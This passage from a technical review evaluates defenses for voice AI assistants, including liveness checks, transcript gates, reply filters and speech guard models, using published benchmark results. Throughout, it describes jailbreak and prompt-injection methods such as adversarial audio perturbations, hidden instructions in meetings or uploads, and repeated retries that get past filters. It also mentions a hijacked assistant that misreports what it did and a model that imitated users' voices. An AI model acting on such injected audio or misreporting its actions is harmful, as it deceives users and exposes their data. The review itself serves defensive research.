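None of these studies connected a liveness check to a spoken-dialogue model. Like an ultrasound detector, the check should work with either a cascade or an end-to-end speech model, so its usefulness depends more on where people use the model than on which type it is.

The check is best suited to a smart speaker at home, where the microphones are built in, the regular users can supply recordings, and a command from a television or a stranger's video is usually unwanted. It could also help against ultrasound attacks, though Meng and colleagues did not test that. The main difficulty arises when a user speaks while the television is on, because background noise makes ArrayID less accurate.

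Checking every utterance in a conversation also creates more chances for error. At 3.9 false alarms per thousand utterances, a conversation in which the user speaks 50 times has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Checking only the wake phrase would avoid most of these interruptions but would let a loudspeaker give commands later in the conversation. A better compromise is to check throughout but act on the result only when the user asks for something risky, such as unlocking a door. If the check fails, the device could ask for a tap on a phone instead of ignoring the command.

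On a phone call to a company's voice assistant, the company usually receives a single compressed signal rather than separate signals from a microphone array. The caller's phone could run the check and report the result, but an attacker may control that phone. An attacker can also send synthetic speech directly into the call without using a loudspeaker. The company therefore has to look for synthetic speech during the call. *SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a detector for phone networks, cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated callers only about 70% of the time. Software isn't yet dependable either. When Sharma and Wang reduced their recordings to the sampling rate of an ordinary phone call, the best detector's equal error rate was 29.5%. At the setting that produces this rate, it would wrongly flag almost 300 of every thousand genuine callers.

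An application that accepts uploaded recordings, such as podcasts or voice messages, can't reject playback without making the upload feature useless. Checking whether the original recording was made by a live person wouldn't help much either, because an attacker can hide instructions in a recording of real people at a meeting. The application receives the audio as a file, however, so it can limit what the model may do with it.

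In a meeting with remote participants, a device that listens through its own microphones picks up live speech from people in the room and everyone else's through a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker can send harmful audio through a call or online meeting, and that it may take control of a nearby device if someone plays it aloud. A liveness check could let the device transcribe every voice but accept commands only from people in the room. This would protect the device but prevent remote colleagues from using it. An assistant that joins the meeting as software receives sound over the network, so it can't use a check that needs a microphone array. It could instead accept commands only from participants who have signed in, although one of them could be the attacker.

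Liveness checks do the most harm to people who speak through a synthetic voice. Müller and colleagues note that synthetic speech can help people with speech impairments. If their device speaks aloud, a liveness check treats every command as an attack, so a more accurate check makes the assistant harder for them to use. ArrayID accepted only about one in 1,700 playbacks. At that rate, someone giving 20 commands a day would get one through about every three months.

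An average false-alarm rate would barely reveal this problem. If one user in a thousand relied on a synthetic voice and gave as many commands as everyone else, the overall rate would rise only from 3.9 to about 4.9 false alarms per thousand commands. Developers need to test the check separately with these users and give them another way to prove that a command is theirs.

Exempting a particular synthetic voice is risky because an attacker could copy it. A safer option is to pair the speech device with the assistant, so that the device sends the words over a secure connection as well as speaking them. The user could also confirm risky commands with a button or a code, if they can operate one. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) addresses how to distinguish permitted uses of a cloned voice from impersonation.

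### Live speakers with harmful requests

Even a perfect liveness check establishes only the source of a sound, not what the words mean or whether the model should obey them. A visitor who tells a smart speaker to unlock the door would pass the check. A live person can also speak through a specially designed tube that changes how a voice system interprets their voice, an attack that Xu and colleagues say can get around liveness checks.

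The check also can't stop a user who speaks a jailbreak aloud. It might block optimized audio or a series of synthetic voices played to a smart speaker, but many jailbreaks depend mainly on their wording, and the user can read them out. ArrayID could tell its 20 users apart with 99.88% accuracy, but recognizing the speaker wouldn't help either, because the attacker in a jailbreak may be the device's owner.

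## Checking a transcript before the model acts

A system has to examine a command's words as well as their source to judge whether a model should obey it. A transcription gate runs speech through a recognizer and lets the speech reach the model only if the transcript passes a filter. This lets developers apply their existing filters for written requests to speech.

A gate works only if the transcript contains the words the model will act on, those words are enough to tell whether the request is acceptable, and the verdict arrives before the model replies or acts. A cascade automatically meets the first requirement. With an end-to-end speech model, the developer has to hope that the recognizer and the model interpret the sound the same way.

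### When the transcript is wrong

Even in a cascade, an adversarial perturbation can make the recognizer write a sentence that nobody spoke. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects such recordings by transcribing each one twice, once as it arrived and once after a slight change to the sound. It then calculates

difference = single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other / length of the longer transcript

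and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. In the researchers' example, the transcript of an altered recording changes from "Browse to evil dot com" to "How is the wether?", a difference of 0.72. A slip such as "wether" for "weather" would score only about 0.06 by itself.

The method relies on adversarial perturbations being easy to disrupt. Hussain and colleagues tested it with five kinds of change to the sound against four attacks, using 100 pairs of normal and adversarial recordings for each attack. Three of the attacks, including those of Carlini and Wagner and of Qin and colleagues, make the recognizer produce a chosen sentence. The check classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly for these attacks, depending on the change used. Accuracy was 83% to 92% for the fourth attack, which only garbles the transcript and so leaves a smaller difference to detect.

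None of those attacks was designed to evade the check. An attacker who knows about it has to find a perturbation that produces the same false sentence before and after the check alters the audio. Hussain and colleagues designed such an attack with complete knowledge of the recognizer and the check. They report that two kinds of alteration resisted it better than simple filtering and compression. One reduces the speech to a mel spectrogram and rebuilds it, and the other does the same with a mathematical model of the human vocal tract. The attack could not easily defeat either, and defeating the spectrogram version required clearly audible noise.

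This is a better result than similar defenses have achieved with images, where attackers who know about the defense usually get past it. But an earlier audio detector also did well in its developers' own tests, and another team later evaded it every time. Audible noise also doesn't hinder a user attempting a jailbreak.

WaveGuard protects the recognizer it runs on, so it is less useful if an end-to-end model acts on the sound and the recognizer only provides a transcript for the gate. Perturbations seldom transfer between unrelated models, so one designed for the speech model may not affect the recognizer. The recognizer would then transcribe the ordinary conversation in the recording both before and after WaveGuard alters the audio, and the gate would approve it while the model followed the hidden instruction. Poor transfer, which usually makes an attack harder, would help the attacker here.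 In the AudioHijack tests, comparing the speech model's own predictions instead did little better than guessing.

The surest way to make the model act on the same words that were checked is to give it the transcript instead of the audio, but this turns the system into a cascade and loses the speaker's tone of voice. A mismatch between the transcript and the model's interpretation of the audio should be less of a problem when nobody is tampering with the audio, since some end-to-end models behave much like a cascade on clear speech.

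Some recordings are also hard for a recognizer to transcribe. Peng and colleagues considered filtering the spoken requests in JALMBench but gave up because a basic recognizer could not accurately transcribe recordings with added noise or altered speed and pitch. The speech models evidently understood many of these recordings, since the attacks often succeeded. A better recognizer might have transcribed them, given that Whisper did better than end-to-end models in Billa's tests with a babble of voices. A transcript check could also reject anything the recognizer can't transcribe confidently, but it would then turn away ordinary users with unfamiliar accents or noisy homes.

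### Small errors and what they cost

A transcript can be almost perfect and still mislead a filter. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, took 100 harmless spoken conversations and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one, producing 24,000 unsafe versions at five levels of severity. AI judges then scored each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If *s*₀ is a judge's average score for the harmless conversations and *s*ᵢ its average at severity *i*, the judge's sensitivity is

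the smallest value of *s*₀ − *s*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to 5

A sensitivity of 0.4 means that unsafe conversations scored on average at least 0.4 lower than harmless ones, even at the severity level the judge was worst at recognizing.

A LLaMA text model had a sensitivity of 0.457 when judging the exact words. With transcripts from Whisper-Large, this fell to 0.282, although Whisper-Large got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. A smaller version of Whisper made nearly three times as many errors, but sensitivity with its transcripts was about the same, at 0.288. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a recognizer will weaken a filter.

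Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a conversation contains few words that reveal the danger, so one transcription mistake can remove the evidence. This is plausible, but they also point out that error rates don't capture changes in how a transcript divides the conversation into turns. Such changes could confuse a judge even if every word were correct.

The effect varied among judges. When Whisper-Large's transcripts replaced the exact ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity fell from 0.08 to 0.015, while MiniCPM-o 4.5's rose from −0.127 to 0.226. A negative value means the judge scored unsafe conversations as safer than harmless ones at some level of severity. All of these judges were general-purpose models instructed to judge, so a filter trained for the job might be less affected by the change in transcripts. A developer can find out only by testing the filter with the recognizer that will supply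 its transcripts.

Training a filter on imperfect transcripts makes it more accurate. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guard model with two parts, one for the words and one for the sound. The first transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of unsafe content. To train the classifier, the researchers converted written examples to synthetic speech and transcribed that speech, so the training text contained typical speech-recognition errors.

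This training raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.902 to 0.936 on one set of speech recordings and from 0.932 to 0.959 on another, removing more than a third of the errors on each set.

Those figures don't show how many of the remaining errors were false alarms. Half of the English examples that Kang and colleagues collected for judging spoken content were harmless but deliberately difficult, using alarming words in innocent settings such as news reports or safety training, so ordinary users would presumably trigger fewer false alarms. Users who speak other languages might get worse protection. The researchers trained the classifier only in English, and its F1 score was 0.862 in English but between 0.56 and 0.69 in the other 16 languages they tested.

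The classifier also labeled every recording correctly in a set made with AdvWave, the strongest attack in JALMBench. This suggests that a gate can work against optimized audio if the recording still contains the harmful words. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored the same if the set contained only attacks. The recordings also target speech models, not AudioGuard, and two of the three researchers had helped develop AdvWave.

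### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript can be correct and complete but still leave out sounds that determine the right response. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests such cases with VoxParity, a collection of 183 imagined phone calls to services such as banks, pharmacies and emergency lines. Each call has at least two audio versions with the same words, and in nearly all the calls the correct action depends on the version. In one call, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off on Friday. In the second version, a medical monitor is beeping in the background, so the company should put the disconnection on hold.

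Mangla checked how much of this information Whisper's transcripts kept. A second voice on the line, such as someone coaching the caller, appeared in one of 36 transcripts, and background events appeared in two of 13. In 150 calls where the important cue was the speaker's delivery, hesitation or identity, the transcripts included none of the added filler words or repetitions. Noise that covered a word, such as a drug name, was the only kind of cue that reliably affected the text, and it did so in all seven calls.

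The missing second voices are a problem for security as well as customer care. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an attacker played disguised instructions while the user was speaking. If a recognizer transcribes only the main speaker, the filter never receives the other voice's words, but an end-to-end model may still act on them. VoxParity was not a study of attacks, and some of its second voices were deliberately faint, so its figures don't show how often this would happen.

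A cascade that acted only on the words carried out the routine request in 58% of the calls where the sound meant it should have protected the caller instead. The 28 systems that received the audio directly still made this mistake in 41% of such calls on average, and the four best made it in 34%. All four could identify the medical monitor when asked what was audible, yet three scheduled the disconnection.

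A transcript could be adequate if it came with a good description of the sound. When Mangla gave a text-only model a written description of the caller's delivery, the model acted correctly in 76% of the emotional calls, while no system using only the audio exceeded 57%. The 76% is a best case because the descriptions came from the instructions Mangla used to create the recordings. When software automatically labeled emotions and background sounds, the cascade did only slightly better than with the transcript alone. The voices were mostly synthetic, so real distress might be easier or harder to recognize.

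AudioGuard takes a similar approach by combining its transcript classifier with a detector for the sound. The detector looks for children's voices, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire or screams. Each rule can combine the two. If *s* is the detector's score for a child's voice, *c* is the classifier's score for sexual content, and *a* and *b* are thresholds, the guard blocks the recording when

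*s* ≥ *a* and *c* ≥ *b*

The operator can change a rule without retraining either part, but poorly chosen thresholds sharply reduce accuracy. With both thresholds at 0.5, average accuracy on the researchers' own recordings was 0.866. It fell to 0.358 with both at 0.1 and to 0.404 with both at 0.9.

The evidence for the sound detector is less dependable than that for the transcript classifier. Kang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.832 for the detector on the first set of speech, compared with 0.357 for Gemini 3. On the second set, they report 0.790 for the detector alone and 0.890 for sound and words together, counting an answer as correct only if both parts were right. A joint score can't be higher than the score for one of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test. The comparison with Gemini 3 also favors AudioGuard, because its detector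 had been trained to recognize public figures.

Data from TikTok suggests that using sound instead of a transcript improves moderation in practice, more for sexual content than for violence. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the company's moderation model that received either a transcript or the sound. They used a score that rewards finding rare violations without raising false alarms. The maximum is 1, and guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence. Using the sound raised the score from 0.447 to 0.554 for sexual content and from 0.559 to 0.580 for violence.

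More than half of each gain came from retraining the rest of the model, not from replacing the transcript. Without that retraining, the scores were 0.488 and 0.562. Ye and colleagues also can't separate the effect of missing sounds from that of transcription errors. Videos and live streams differ from requests to an assistant, and a request for instructions to make a weapon is usually dangerous in any tone of voice. A gate that checks only words should therefore do better against ordinary jailbreaks than these results for sexual content might suggest.

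A transcript filter will do worse against hidden instructions, because their words can be harmless in themselves. The filter needs information about where each sentence came from. This is easy to provide for an uploaded recording, since nothing in the file is a command from the user, and the filter can check for sentences that give the assistant instructions. It is much harder with a microphone in a room full of people. The filter also has to check typed text and the transcript together, to catch requests that a user splits between the two.

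### Waiting for the verdict

AudioGuard took an average of 1.42 seconds to check a recording on a single graphics card. Gemini 3, used as a judge, took 3.25 seconds, including the time to send the recording over the internet. In a turn-based system that waits for about 0.3 seconds of silence before it treats a request as finished, AudioGuard's check would bring the pause to about 1.7 seconds. The model could prepare its reply during the check and hold it until the verdict arrives, so the pause need not be much longer than 1.7 seconds.

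These times are for complete recordings and don't measure the delay in a live conversation. A recognizer that transcribes while the user is speaking has less left to do at the end, which could shorten the wait considerably.

In full-duplex conversation, it may also be unclear when a request is complete. Suppose a user says, "How do I get rid of a body," pauses, and adds, "of standing water behind my house?" A filter that judges the first half raises a false alarm, but if it waits for the second half, the model may already have started to answer during the pause. An innocent opening can also lead to a dangerous request.

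The developer also has to decide how much of the conversation to give the filter each time. In tests by Ivry and Watanabe, the LLaMA judge's sensitivity differed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. They suggest scoring turns separately where consistency matters. This would also give the filter less text to process, but the filter could miss a harmful request that a user spreads over several turns.

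Delaying an action is much easier than delaying speech. Few people would mind waiting another second and a half for an email to go out or a door to unlock, so a system could let the model talk freely but hold its actions until the gate has finished. The gate could check each action against the transcript. If the model is about to send an email and nobody in the transcript asked for one, the system could block it or ask the user. In principle, this would stop some hidden instructions that never appear in the transcript, because the resulting actions would have no matching request. It would not stop the model from speaking a dangerous answer aloud.

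### Filtering the reply

A filter on replies avoids many of these difficulties, because disguising a request doesn't disguise the answer. Most models that reply in speech also produce the reply as text, so the filter can check the exact words without a speech recognizer.

Peng and colleagues tested two such filters, Meta's open guard model Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, on the 12 models in JALMBench. They also tried written warnings that told the speech model to refuse harmful audio. The table gives the average attack success rate with each filter and with the most effective warning. The last column covers the plain requests and all eight attacks.

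| Safeguard | Plain spoken requests | Persuasive wording | Strongest audio attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 35.7% |
| Azure | 12.6% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 43.1% |
| Written warning | 9.4% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% |

Llama Guard reduced unsafe answers from 53 to about one per 246 plain requests. Against the strongest audio attack, it lowered the success rate by only 15 percentage points. This is surprising, because the attack's disguise should not affect this filter.

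Part of the explanation is that the stronger attacks allow many tries. The persuasive attack uses 40 versions of each request and succeeds if any of them works, and the audio attack can revise a request up to 30 times. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful replies and an attacker obtains 20 harmful replies to the same request. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one reply gets through is

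1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A filter can therefore be quite accurate on single replies and still fail against a persistent attacker. However, for the requests that still succeeded, Llama Guard more than doubled the average number of tries that three of the attacks needed. A service could take advantage of this by suspending an account after several blocked replies.

The attacks can also change how the answer looks. A filter can easily recognize the plain answer that a plain request tends to produce, but a request framed as research or fiction may produce the same information in a form that looks more respectable. Some of the remaining successes could also be due to Llama Guard and the AI judge that graded the answers applying different standards, though their verdicts evidently matched on almost all the answers to plain requests.

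Llama Guard was also handicapped in these tests because it received each reply without the request. Without the request, a reply such as "Yes, the second one is stronger" could be about coffee or poison. A developer who already has a transcript could give the filter both the request and the reply, which should help in such cases even if the transcript contains a few errors.

The written warning had the lowest average, but it reduced accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions by up to 6.3%. The two filters had little effect on that test. The filters' result is only mildly reassuring, because general-knowledge questions rarely produce answers that a filter might mistake for harmful ones. A better test would use harmless questions about medicines, crime or security, where wrongful refusals are more likely.

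Reply filters are weakest against a hijacked assistant, because its replies can look acceptable. If the model emails the user's calendar to a stranger and then says, "Done, here is your summary," the filter does not flag the reply.

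## Safeguards built for speech

Filters for transcripts and replies mostly reuse protections built for text. Developers can also train a model to refuse spoken requests, or add a guard that examines the sound along with the words. OpenAI has described its safeguards for two generations of voice models, and academic researchers have tried other methods on open models.

### GPT-4o and text tests read aloud

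GPT-4o was the end-to-end model that OpenAI first used for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted its written safety tests to synthetic speech and graded a transcript of each spoken reply. The model avoided unsafe content in 95% of text cases and 93% of speech cases. It avoided wrongful refusals in 81% of text cases and 82% of speech cases.

OpenAI concluded that refusal training on text had carried over to audio. The scores support this for clear speech, as do the later JALMBench and *VoxSafeBench* results for GPT-4o-Audio. Still, unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%, a relative increase of 40%.

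OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic recordings leave out much of ordinary conversation, such as background noise and people talking over one another. Its testers found signs that noise, echo, poor sound quality and interruptions while the model was speaking could weaken its safety behavior. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal, gave no rates, and listed the problem among those for which its defenses were new or unfinished.

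Speech also creates risks that text training can't cover. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI trained it to use a few approved voices and added a program that cuts off a reply if the voice differs from them. In the company's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about one in 20 of its alarms was false.

OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted questions, such as who first spoke a famous line, rose from 70% to 83%. Training for a narrow risk can therefore make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

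### Checks during a GPT-Live conversation

GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks both sides of its conversations as they happen. If the system detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or display sources of support. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

This design is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't report the error rates of these checks or how long they take. So readers can't tell how much of an unsafe reply a user might hear before the system interrupts it, or how often the system interrupts a harmless one.

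OpenAI also tested the models with these checks switched off, which shows how well the models' training protects them on its own. Testers inside and outside the company tried children's voices, impersonation, scams and altered audio, among other things. After two more rounds of testing, OpenAI said its fixes for the problems found were robust.

OpenAI published no success rates for the altered audio and did not describe the alterations, which could have been anything from café noise to perturbations optimized against the model. The card therefore doesn't show whether the weakness to noise, echo and interruptions that testers noticed in 2024 persists. It also contains no test of hidden instructions. At launch, the GPT-Live models had little access to tools of their own and could not run code, which limits what a hijacked model could do directly. But they can delegate difficult work to OpenAI's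 more capable models.

### How much the new scores show

OpenAI compared the GPT-Live models with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of prompts. The production prompts came from conversations users had agreed to share. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table gives the larger model's scores. A score of 1 would mean that every reply was safe.

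| Category | Production, old | Production, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

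For illicit behavior on the synthetic prompts, failures fell from 37% to 3%, and the smaller GPT-Live model improved by the same amount. The choice of prompts exaggerates this gain, because OpenAI built the production set around cases that the old models handled poorly and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected them to do worst.

This effect can be strong. In an invented example, an old model and a new one each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only ten failures in common. A developer builds a test from the 100 prompts that the old model fails and 100 that it passes. The old model scores 0.50. The new model typically fails ten prompts in each half, so it scores 0.90 without being any safer overall.

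OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme in every category, because the old model scored 0.96 in two categories of the production set. GPT-Live-1's score is also more informative than its gain over the old model, because nobody chose the prompts to suit it. It gave safe replies to 97% of a deliberately difficult set.

Even so, that score has several possible explanations. OpenAI tested the models with delegation switched on, as in the product. This setup is right for predicting what users will experience, but it doesn't separate the voice model's own refusals from those of the stronger models that help it. The card also doesn't give a wrongful refusal rate, unlike the GPT-4o card, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

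The synthetic set also provides little evidence about unusual sounds. Kang and colleagues argue that simply converting written prompts to speech tests a safeguard only on what a transcript filter would handle. The production set began as real audio, but OpenAI reports that it transcribed the recordings before generating the replies and doesn't specify whether the models received the audio or the transcript.

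GPT-Live-1 improved on synthetic prompts about emotional reliance but did worse on production ones, although OpenAI notes that the decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that good results on constructed cases may not carry over to real conversations, which are often longer, more ambiguous and more persistent.

### A speech guard and a written instruction

Independent researchers can test defenses on open models and publish both kinds of error. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, which measured the effect of trying 20 voices and languages, also tested two defenses on the same ten models. The first, VoiceShield, is a guard model based on Whisper that checks each recording before the speech model receives it. The second is a defensive prompt, a standing written instruction to refuse dangerous spoken requests but answer harmless ones normally, even on sensitive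 subjects.

The table gives the average attack success rate for each kind of request, followed by the wrongful refusal rate on 100 harmless requests.

| Request | No defense | Speech guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
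| Any of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Any of 20 signal edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Wrongful refusals | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include plain speech. For the five attacks alone, they are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

The guard nearly eliminated openly worded jailbreaks but left more than half of the unsafe answers to plain requests. It seems to detect jailbreak phrasing better than dangerous subjects. It also did almost nothing against the attack that uses 20 voices and languages, which succeeds if just one recording gets past the guard. Its main advantage is speed, at 0.136 seconds per recording.

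The defensive prompt blocked far more attacks, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. *SARSteer*, which proposes another defense for speech models, also found that such prompts make models refuse harmless speech.

If a service receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and the harmful requests succeed at the average rate, the results are as follows.

| Defense | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
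|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 16,900 |
| Speech guard | 165 | 30,400 |
| Defensive prompt | 64 | 45,600 |

The guard prevents 80 unsafe answers and turns away about 13,500 more harmless requests. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the reduction in attack success and *r* the increase in wrongful refusals, the cost of preventing one unsafe answer is

(1 − *h*) × *r* / (*h* × *s*)

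extra refusals. This comes to about 168 for the guard and 159 for the defensive prompt. The prompt looks much stricter, but it costs slightly less for each unsafe answer it prevents.

Most of the harmful requests would probably be plain ones. If all of them were, the number of refusals would rise to about 500 for the guard and 420 for the prompt, because fewer plain requests succeed in the first place and there is less to prevent.

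These figures probably overstate how many harmless requests an ordinary service would refuse, because some of the harmless test requests concerned sensitive subjects. Even if the extra refusals were ten times rarer in normal use, the guard would still refuse about 17 harmless requests for each unsafe answer it prevented at the average attack rate. The guard makes more sense where harmful requests are common. If they made up 10% of requests instead of 1%, the original figure of 168 harmless requests refused per unsafe answer prevented would fall to about 15. A service could therefore reserve its strictest instruction for accounts that have already drawn several warnings.

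The prompt's drawbacks also depend heavily on the model. It raised wrongful refusals from 5% to 14% for MiDashengLM, an open speech model, but from 1% to 51% for Voxtral Small. For Voxtral Small, it even raised the success rate of harmful requests placed among harmless ones, from 39% to 50%. The test used only 100 requests, so some of that rise may be due to chance, but developers can't assume that an instruction will work on one model because it works on another.

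### A guard trained on mixed sounds

VoiceShield was weak against requests that mix harmful and harmless content. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for such cases in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*. (A different Yang led *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*.) SALMONN-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that examines speech, other sounds and any typed text together. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples, roughly 1,800 of them harmless.

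The tests used three kinds of recording. The first overlapped harmful speech with harmless speech. The second combined harmless speech with sexual, violent or criminal sounds in the background. The third was a conversation between two speakers about something dangerous, accompanied by a typed question that looked innocent on its own. The table compares the attack success rates for SALMONN-Guard and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

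| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Harmful background sounds | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Dialogue with typed question | 63.9% | 14.1% |
| All recordings | 66.8% | 11.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives the guard's overall rate as about 20%, but the results for the separate attacks average 11.3%.)

The dialogue result is the most relevant to jailbreaks because a successful attack there means the model gave harmful help. For the other two kinds, the researchers asked the model whether a recording was suitable to play in a given situation, such as with a five-year-old present, and counted approval as a successful attack. Gemini's 88.6% therefore shows it often overlooked inappropriate sounds, not that it gave dangerous instructions. SALMONN-Guard also had the advantage of training on the same three kinds of attack, though with different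 requests.

The guard's results on two JALMBench attacks that were absent from its training are better evidence that it generalizes. Spoken requests with part of the content moved between text and audio succeeded in none of 246 attempts, and edited speech succeeded in 3% of 1,800. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 13.4% and 23.0%.

The guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. A guard with a true false-alarm rate of 0.75% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. In the service with 99,000 harmless requests, that rate would produce about 740 wrongful refusals, far fewer than VoiceShield. But the recordings were a control for the overlapping speech and background sounds, so they don't show how often the guard would reject an innocent question about a tense but harmless conversation, such as a scene from a crime drama.

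Yang and colleagues did not test their guard against an adaptive attacker. The guard is itself a speech model that an attacker can download, so its results on fixed recordings are weak evidence of how it would perform against sounds designed to evade it.

### Cleaning up the sound

A developer can also try to destroy an adversarial perturbation before it affects the model. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio with harmful spoken questions whose audio they had optimized to prevent a refusal. Without a defense, the model responded safely to 20.5% of these recordings. An ordinary noise-reduction program raised that share to 99.2%.

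The program also removed some useful sound. On clean speech without an attack, the model's transcription errors rose from 2.6 to 3.4 words per 100, and a grader's usefulness score for its replies fell from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. An earlier defense, which added random noise to disrupt the perturbation, did much more damage. Even its mildest version raised the errors to 7.3 words per 100.

Djanibekov and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by changing only part of the model's internal calculation. They identified the artificial neurons whose outputs an attack altered most, then replaced those outputs with the ones the model produced for a clean version of the recording. If *A*(*x*) is a neuron's output for the clean recording *x*, and δ is the perturbation, the replacement is

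*A*(*x* + δ) ← *A*(*x*)

Replacing 5% of the outputs in the language model was enough for strong protection, and the usefulness score stayed at 6.80. The reported share of safe replies with this method was as high as 99%.

However, a real system receives only the altered recording. The researchers measured safety with the original clean recordings, but measured usefulness with estimates of them produced by noise reduction. The two results therefore come from different versions of the defense, and the safety of the practical version, which uses noise reduction, remains uncertain. The method also triples the computation.

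The 99% figures may also be too high because the test searched replies for particular phrases and could count a meaningless reply as safe. The researchers argue that the test is demanding because they had full access to the model when they made their recordings, but they designed those recordings against the model without its defense. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 perturbations also failed when someone added noise, until the pair designed them to survive it.

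### Turning recognition into refusal

Some jailbreaks succeed even though the model's internal representations distinguish the harmful request from harmless ones. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found this in six open models. Using the models' middle and later layers, a simple classifier could usually separate successful jailbreaks from harmless recordings, while the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. The classifier may partly have learned how jailbreak recordings differ in style, but the finding fits earlier evidence that models can detect a risk without acting on it.

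AEGIS adds two small components to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The first reads a representation *h* from a middle layer and calculates a risk score *g* between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, the second changes the representations in later layers:

*h* ← *h* + α × *g* × *u*(*h*)

Here *u*(*h*) is a correction trained to produce refusals, and α is its strength. The system increases α until the model meets a preset criterion for refusing. It makes no correction for low-risk requests.

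Across the six models and three sets of jailbreaks, AEGIS reduced the rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the researchers excluded the tested set from the training data, the rate was 2.6%, which is a better guide to new attacks. Protection was uneven in that test, and Voxtral Small still gave unsafe replies to 10.3% of requests in one set and 13.2% in another.

Wrongful refusals rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, from about 17%, though Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal. Gemma 4 E4B's rate nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%. The harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the increase should be smaller in ordinary use.

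If 1% of requests are harmful, the results for unfamiliar jailbreaks imply about 45 extra refusals for each unsafe answer prevented, compared with about 160 for the defensive prompt. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and requests. The risk score seems to limit wrongful refusals. In Qwen2-Audio, applying the correction to every request raised them by 21.9 points, while applying it selectively raised them by 5.3.

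The researchers also tested other defenses on Qwen2-Audio. *ALMGuard* adds a small perturbation to the sound, meant to trigger the model's existing safety behavior. *SARSteer* shifts the model's representations toward refusal. A simpler method first processes the speech with Whisper. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for each set of jailbreaks and the change in wrongful refusals. The AEGIS figures are for jailbreak sets that AEGIS was not trained on.

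| Defense | *Audio Jailbreak* set | JALMBench set | Dialogues | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | no change |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 points |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 points |
| Whisper | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 points |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 points |

ALMGuard did not help at all in this test, and SARSteer helped only with very serious drawbacks. A competing team ran the test and retrained both methods on its own data, so the results may not show either method at its best. They do show that a defense can become much less useful outside the conditions it was designed for.

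Whisper's results show why a defense shouldn't be judged by one attack. Whisper almost eliminated the dialogue jailbreaks that SALMONN-Guard was built to catch, with few extra refusals, but it nearly doubled the unsafe replies to the JALMBench set.

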